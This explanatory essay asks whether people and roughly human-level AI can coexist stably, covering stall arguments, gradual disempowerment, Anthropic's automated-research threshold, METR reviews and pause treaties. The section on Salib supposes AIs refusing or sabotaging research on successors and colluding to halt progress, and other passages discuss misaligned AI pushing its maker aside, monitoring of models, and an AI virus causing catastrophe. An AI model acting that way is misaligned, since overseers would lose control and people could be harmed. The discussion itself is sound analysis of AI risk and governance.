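- Small disturbances die out. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, but a marble balanced on an upturned bowl rolls further and further away.

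A coexistence can be stable in one sense and not in another. A dictator who replaced the police with mediocre machines would take control away from most people, even if machines became no more capable. Machine ability could also rise for a century while people stayed in charge. And fifty quiet years wouldn't prove that disturbances die out, since there may not have been any.

### Reasons to expect a stall

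Anthropic considers a stall possible. Many of its measurements show exponential growth, but an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, looks much the same at first. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another follows an S-curve that starts the same way but levels off at 100. After three years the first has reached 8 and the second about 7.5, a difference measurement error could easily hide. After seven years they have reached 128 and 56.

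The curve might flatten because more data and computing don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models. Chip factories and power grids might also expand too slowly, or a sudden loss of chips or electricity might slow progress.

Anthropic still thinks a stall is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve and none has flattened yet. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an S-curve does not visibly flatten in its early part, and the ability machines are most likely to lack is one that people find hard to measure.

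Even if progress stalled, most of these causes would only delay it. Power stations take years rather than generations to build, and somebody could have the missing idea at any time. Only something like Good's ceiling on machine intelligence could make a stall permanent.

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks and say it is hard to tell which would halt progress for years and which would only slow it. The closest to a permanent limit is what they call the "abstraction barrier". Today's models may be good at recombining human concepts but unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Models with this limit would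 have to learn new concepts from the physical world, at the speed of experiments.

Such a barrier could keep machines from designing their successors alone for a long time, but people could still supply the new concepts, as they did with the Transformer. Anthropic points out that ideas that significant arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Machines that can't get past the barrier could still do much of the incremental work.

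Salvaggio gives a more specific reason why judgement might lag. Many recent gains come from a training method that rewards a model when a program verifies its answer. This works well for code and mathematics, but no program can verify that a research question was worth asking. In a summer 2026 study, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had human researchers grade the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they didn't respond to feedback or change course when an approach was obviously failing.

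That fits the results from TasteVal, where models chose experiments well when they had a clear score to aim for and worse when they didn't. But both studies show the limits of machines in 2026, which may not be permanent. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world profoundly but slowly, much as electricity did. Interest in their view surged in 2025 after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call the surge strange, because they had never predicted that AI's abilities would stop improving. They think its effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

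Their reason is that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give programming as an example. The language model comes first, then a product such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start to make simple apps with it, and much later society may adapt to software that everyone can customize. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

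Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because building and deploying powerful AI is limited by many things outside the system, and a better technical design doesn't remove those limits. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at some important tasks, such as forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

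This is mainly an argument that people will keep control, since slow effects give them time to respond. It is a weaker argument that AI models will stop improving. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but an AI laboratory can start using it the day it is ready. Models could therefore improve quickly inside laboratories while most of society barely changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that laboratories depend on the slower world outside for chips, electricity and money, but this would limit progress only if those supplies ran short. They also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but most of the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development appeared later.

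### Machines that need people

AI systems depend on people for electricity and repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about how long this will last. They debate when AI will become "self-sufficient", meaning that if every human died, AI systems could run the mines, power plants and chip factories they need, and go on increasing their own numbers.

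Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median guess of fifty years.

Lee's main reason is that things in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he had visited a company whose small delivery robots, basically boxes on wheels, already worked well. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Replacing people would require far better machines. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless in most jobs. Lee thinks that even after somebody has a robot with all the necessary abilities, making enough of them would take another ten to twenty years.

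A lot of essential knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI would make existing robots far more useful. Companies also have a strong incentive to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers, because chipmakers are already struggling to keep up with demand. A machine that learns quickly could work out the rest by trial and error.

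Lee's examples make his slower forecast for robots the more convincing one, though Cotra also allows that a superintelligent system might invent tiny self-replicating machines and so need few robots. But even if Lee is right, machines' dependence on people would do little to stop them from becoming more capable. Designing an AI system mostly involves thinking, programming and running experiments on computers, and machines could learn to do all of that long before they could repair a power line.

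Machines' dependence on people also doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control. Lee himself describes a society in which people are still essential, but an AI makes all the important decisions and they wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them what to do. He thinks this could become technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace the people, though he doubts that anyone would put up with it.

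The more people the machines need, the more bargaining power people keep. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. It would be very hard to threaten or bribe that many, but much easier to control a few thousand.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

Machines might also stay at about human level because they avoided building anything better. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from a familiar argument about why advanced AI could be dangerous to people. It is hard to make an AI system pursue exactly the goals its maker intends, a problem known as alignment, and a highly capable system with the wrong goals might push its maker aside. Salib argues that an AI would face the same danger from a more capable AI that it had built. (The argument doesn't require machines to have feelings. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something,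 he means that it acts as if it did.)

Suppose an AI gets credit for each paper clip it makes. It builds a more capable AI and gives it the same goal, so the new machine gets credit for each paper clip that *it* makes. The two now compete for the same steel, and the new machine is better at getting it, so the original earns less credit than if it had never built the new one.

Whether an AI would improve itself then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a more capable system. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognise the danger might go ahead. But Salib thinks that roughly human-level intelligence is more than enough to see the danger, whereas alignment is still hard even for people. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also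 thinks machines might be better than people at cooperating to avoid an arms race.

The main reply is that an AI could improve itself without building a rival. It could move to faster chips, add memory, train tools for particular jobs, or run copies of itself that shut down after finishing one task. These all carry some risk, but much less than training a new system from scratch. They may also bring smaller gains, although small gains have added up to most of the progress in AI so far.

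For now, an AI's preferences also matter little, since people decide whether to train the next model. A reluctant machine could hold back progress only if it could refuse or sabotage the work. If machines did this together and succeeded, AI ability might stop increasing, but only because people had lost control over AI research. So Salib's argument can't support a coexistence that is stable in both senses, unless people and machines happened to agree to stop.

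### People would keep improving the machines

People can still improve a machine that can't improve its own design, and they have strong reasons to, since a better model can win customers or a military advantage. Genewein and colleagues describe a kind of natural selection, in which companies and countries that adopt powerful technologies tend to grow at the expense of those that don't. *Lossy self-improvement* describes an industry narrowing to two or three leading laboratories, but two are enough for a race. According to Anthropic, if one laboratory stopped on its own, that would mainly change which laboratory was in front.

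The machines also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a given piece of AI work by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They also cite an estimate that the number of AI workers the world can run might grow about 25-fold a year. Even if no single machine got smarter, companies could organise millions of them into AI research teams that might be more capable than any member.

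These figures probably overstate what would happen in a real stall. Much of the fall in cost comes from research, so a shortage of new ideas would presumably slow the fall too. But hardware alone has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for decades. If that continued, the same money would buy nearly 60 times as much computing after ten years.

Millions of limited machines may still be unable to do what one good researcher can, particularly if they all have the same blind spot. But people looking for the missing idea would have far more help than researchers have today, and the plateau would end once any one of them found it.

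### How long a gap might take to close

A simple example shows how much this help might shorten a plateau. Suppose people working at the old pace would need six years, a figure invented for illustration, to get from today's machines to ones that can design their successors alone. The faster rates are the low end, middle and high end of METR's range for how much progress at Anthropic had sped up.

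| Rate of progress | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Old rate | 6 |
| 1.3 times the old rate | 4.6 |
| Twice the old rate | 3 |
| Three times the old rate | 2 |

The example assumes a constant rate. If progress kept speeding up, from twice the old rate in the first year to three times in the second and four times in the third, the gap would close in two years and three months.

It also assumes that whatever machines lack is improving as fast as everything else. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the missing ability may be the judgement needed for poorly specified ones. If that judgement is still improving at the old rate, closing the gap will take the full six years, however fast programming scores rise. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, we can't estimate how long that will take by multiplying the old rate.

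The size of the gap matters more than the speed-up. At twice the old rate, a gap that would have taken sixty years to close would still take thirty, which most people would call a long coexistence. So someone can accept METR's figures and still expect a plateau lasting decades if they think the gap is very large.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark knows Anthropic's unpublished results, but the company benefits when people expect rapid progress.

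### Losing control while ability stands still

Even if machines never crossed the gap, people might gradually lose control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any machine trying to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because those institutions need human workers.

A coffee shop serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If machines did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

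Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. If a government mistreats its citizens too badly, its own police may refuse to enforce its orders. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of governments funded mainly by taxes from AI, especially if machines also do the policing.

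The government could address the economic problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but it would make the political problem worse, because people would depend on the government for their living and it would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will gradually improve until they can compete with people at almost everything. If machines stopped improving in 2026, people would still have to do much of the work, so employers and governments would have to keep them reasonably happy. But companies have only begun to use machines' existing abilities. Anthropic expects that, even with today's models, a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. People might also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave them with less to offer even if machines never took those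 jobs.

People's influence could therefore go on shrinking for years after the machines stopped improving. How far it shrank would depend on how widely the remaining work was shared. Most people would keep their bargaining power if nearly everyone did some of the work, but if a few thousand specialists did it all, they would have plenty of power and everybody else would have very little.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their rights tend to resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.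 Such resistance would tend to restore coexistence when something disturbed it.

This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the marble would return to where it started. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. AI also creates groups that depend on it for a living and would defend it, so the result might be a long conflict. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI alone could cause great upheaval before the technology arrives. Such a society might keep control of its machines and still be unstable.

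### Harm from machines that cannot improve themselves

Limited machines can also do serious damage. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a computer virus that has some AI but cannot improve itself. It could look for security flaws, adapt to many kinds of hardware and write emails that trick people into installing it. If it reached enough robots or vehicles, or a few systems that control nuclear weapons, it could cause a global catastrophe. A large swarm of armed drones could do similar harm if someone gave it the wrong command.

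Parts of this no longer seem far-fetched. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of a project to fix them. Finding flaws had become so easy that the difficulty was now fixing them quickly enough. Attackers can also use such a machine to find flaws.

Turchin and Denkenberger add that the danger from such a virus would grow if superintelligent AI took longer to arrive, because there would be more machines to infect in the meantime. A long plateau isn't necessarily safe. If, for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe of this kind were 1% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 39% over fifty years and 63% over a hundred. People could lower the risk with better defences, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the coexistence lasted.

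### What would settle the disagreement

Separating ability from control removes some of the disagreement. Anthropic could be right that models will keep improving quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that most of society will change slowly. They disagree about whether slow change outside the laboratories can limit progress inside them. If models kept improving as fast as before when spending on chips levelled off, that would suggest it can't. If progress slowed as soon as money or electricity ran short, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case.

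A more important disagreement is whether models' research judgement will improve the way their programming did. One could repeat the study that Salvaggio describes with each new generation of models, using research questions that no model has seen. One disappointing model would be weak evidence either way, but if the grades stayed flat for several generations while programming scores kept rising, that would be good evidence that something essential was missing and that a long plateau was likely. If the grades rose too, the plateau would probably be short.

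On the physical side, Cotra wants somebody to map everything that goes into producing AI, count the people it depends on and track how that number changes. Lee would watch humanoid robots, especially what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robots in general improved quickly but few humanoid ones appeared, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still essential for the last 1% of many jobs.

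It is harder to test whether disturbances would die out, because small ones may not reveal what a large one would do. The best evidence would probably come from places where people have already lost work or rights to AI. If people there win protections that survive for years, even though competitors elsewhere have none, the resistance Jedlička describes can last. If the companies bound by those protections fail, or governments give way to competition, the drift Kulveit and colleagues describe is stronger.

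## Whether people could keep machines below the threshold

People could also deliberately try to make a coexistence last. They would have to agree on a limit, either an ability that machines must not gain or a use that nobody may put them to. Somebody would have to notice when a machine came close to the limit, and its builders would then have to slow down or stop.

### The line in Anthropic's policy

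AI companies' safety policies usually name abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, along with the precautions the company will take if a model gains one. Automated AI research is one of these abilities. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's policy gives two ways of reaching the threshold:

- A single model could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
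- The company's models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they normally would, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

A company that doubled its pace by hiring more people or buying more chips would not meet the doubling test. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. A company can move very fast without its gains compounding, so the test also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to speed progress up even more.

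On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is going.

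Counting expectations makes sense because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is already finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing doesn't include the models' names, the size of the expected speed-up or its date.

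Anthropic treats this threshold as a warning. It plans to supervise AI development more closely at that point, but nothing in its plans would halt development or keep machines below the threshold. It intends to record all critical AI development and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by its staff and its models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own.

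### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, dealt with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and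 reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR's more basic objection was that AI could accelerate research dramatically before automating all of it. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction, progress could be many times faster, but a test for full automation would not detect the speed-up.

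METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this mostly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of use without any credible sign that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic updated the threshold before publishing its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. METR saw the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

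Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Cotra, writing in November about the evidence up to October, thought it had. Measurement alone is unlikely to settle such cases. METR's range for October was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is too wide to show whether the company was above or below 2.

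In a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the risk that models might act against their developers' intentions. They agreed with Anthropic that this risk was low too, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. If that is right, the margin of safety shrinks as the models improve, unless the safeguards also improve.

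### Testing a model or measuring a laboratory

If machines need a certain level of ability to improve their own design, a regulator can test one model at a time. A simple rule could ban training or using any model that passes a particular test of, say, research taste. Models that fail the test would be fairly safe, and companies could sell them freely.

A rule to keep machines below the threshold requires a test that can still distinguish between strong models, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The rule could also fail if a laboratory had people work with many models that had each passed the test.

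If weaker machines contribute from the start, people have to decide how much help is too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly describes recursive self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At one end, companies use AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds another, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants to ban the far end and looks for a principled place to draw the line before it.

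Testing models one at a time is not enough if what matters is the strength of the feedback. An inspector would also need to know how a laboratory divides its money between staff, experiments and running AI models, and how much more research it gets done after each new model. METR's May review recommends tracking some of this, including spending on research and the efficiency of algorithms, because these figures could change before test scores do.

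The inspector would also have to look at more than one laboratory. Two laboratories that learn from each other can pass the feedback threshold together even if neither would alone. Each laboratory could then stay within its own limit while gains compounded across the industry. A public body with access to several laboratories might notice this if it could trace how improvements spread between them.

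A feedback threshold also gives regulators more to adjust. They could limit how much computing a laboratory uses for AI research without restricting its models. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, prefers such limits to blocking models that reach an ability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

### Slowing the loop

Amodei proposes to stop short of full self-improvement by imposing a waiting period. A company that builds a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would not be allowed to use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Each gain in ability would take longer to feed back into research, so gains would compound more slowly.

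Lifland has modelled how much this wait would delay automation. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in an AI model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. These estimates are medians, and the ranges around them are very wide.

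Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both assessments could be right. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so it recovers much of the lost progress when training starts.

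These measures give people more time, but how much they need is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to study alignment. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

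Countries might still adopt their own rules before an international deal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed in a given jurisdiction, which can be one country or the whole world. It suggests starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for other countries.

### Agreements to slow down or stop

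In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says a joint slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. If this were possible, Anthropic expects it would also slow down or pause for a time.

Anthropic says that an agreement to pause must specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes, but it doesn't propose answers. People can easily support a pause in these terms and then disagree about whether it is time for one.

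The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI, went into much more detail in a draft treaty in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limited computing directly. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, well below what the leading models of the time needed, and allow runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility open to monitoring.

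An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them, working at half that speed, would need about four years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would therefore take years to exceed the limit.

The limits in the MIRI treaty would apply whether or not a model had failed a test. They would come into force in stages after countries joined, and an international body would check compliance by tracking chips and inspecting how people used them. The limits would last until AI development could continue without the dangers the drafters fear, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems in the meantime. Of all these proposals, the treaty comes closest to a plan for living with limited machines for a long time.

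The British government's proposal is about control instead of ability. In November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Because humans must *always* keep control, the commitment would need no trigger and have no condition for ending. But it would allow machines to become far more capable, as long as people still supervised them.

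### Hidden training runs

Anthropic considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the enormous computing infrastructure behind leading AI systems as another complication in monitoring or enforcing a slowdown.

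But the size of that infrastructure also helps inspectors. Tens of thousands of advanced chips are harder to hide than a computer program, because they need a supplier, a building and a lot of power. The MIRI treaty therefore tracks chips rather than relying only on catching training runs in progress. Chips sold before the treaty would be its weak point, because inspectors would first have to find them.

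Inspectors inside the companies could catch things that counting chips would miss. Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as some banks do with government supervisors. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for others and has begun working with such evaluators.

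METR's reviews show that reviewers' access has improved quickly but is still limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For its November assessment, METR saw much more and had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might have helped other developers.

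Any agreement would face the problem that the facts that best show how fast a laboratory is moving may also help its rivals move faster. Evaluators could see everything and publish only whether the laboratory had kept its promise, but then the rivals would have to trust the evaluators. A government asked to give up its own AI programme would probably want inspectors it had helped to choose.

### The temptation to carry on

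Even with good inspection, each party would gain by continuing while the others stopped. Anthropic expects that whoever did so could take the lead, and it has a strong incentive to continue itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it delayed its next training run without an industry-wide slowdown, so it will accept some disadvantage on its own, though not necessarily a large one.

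The temptation to cheat on an agreement depends on whether gains in AI research fade or compound from one generation to the next. If they fade, a secret head start of a few months may stay about that size, but if they compound, it can grow into a lead that nobody can close. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep if countries make it before AI research passes the threshold where gains start to compound.

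Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. Under this plan, if China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

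This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, unless such verification is unlikely to exist in time. Anthropic gives some grounds for thinking so. Countries have verified the destruction of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that kind of system and the trust behind it took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

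### Better algorithms

A limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has recently been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take fewer than 4 × 10^22. The 16 chips that needed four years to train it could then do so in under eight weeks. After ten years, a single H100 could do it in less than ten hours.

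The coalition could lower its limits each year to keep up, but it would eventually have to police ordinary computers. So MIRI's treaty also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban should slow the improvement considerably, because the threefold rate came from a large industry running expensive experiments, and a few people working in secret would discover much less.

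Research is harder to police than chips because a few people with an idea and some code can do it. They could also get help from AI systems that a treaty leaves legal. AlphaEvolve, which used language models that are now well behind the best, found ways to make Gemini's training more efficient. A ban on more capable machines would not stop existing ones from doing such work, so the treaty would also have to restrict what people use them for.
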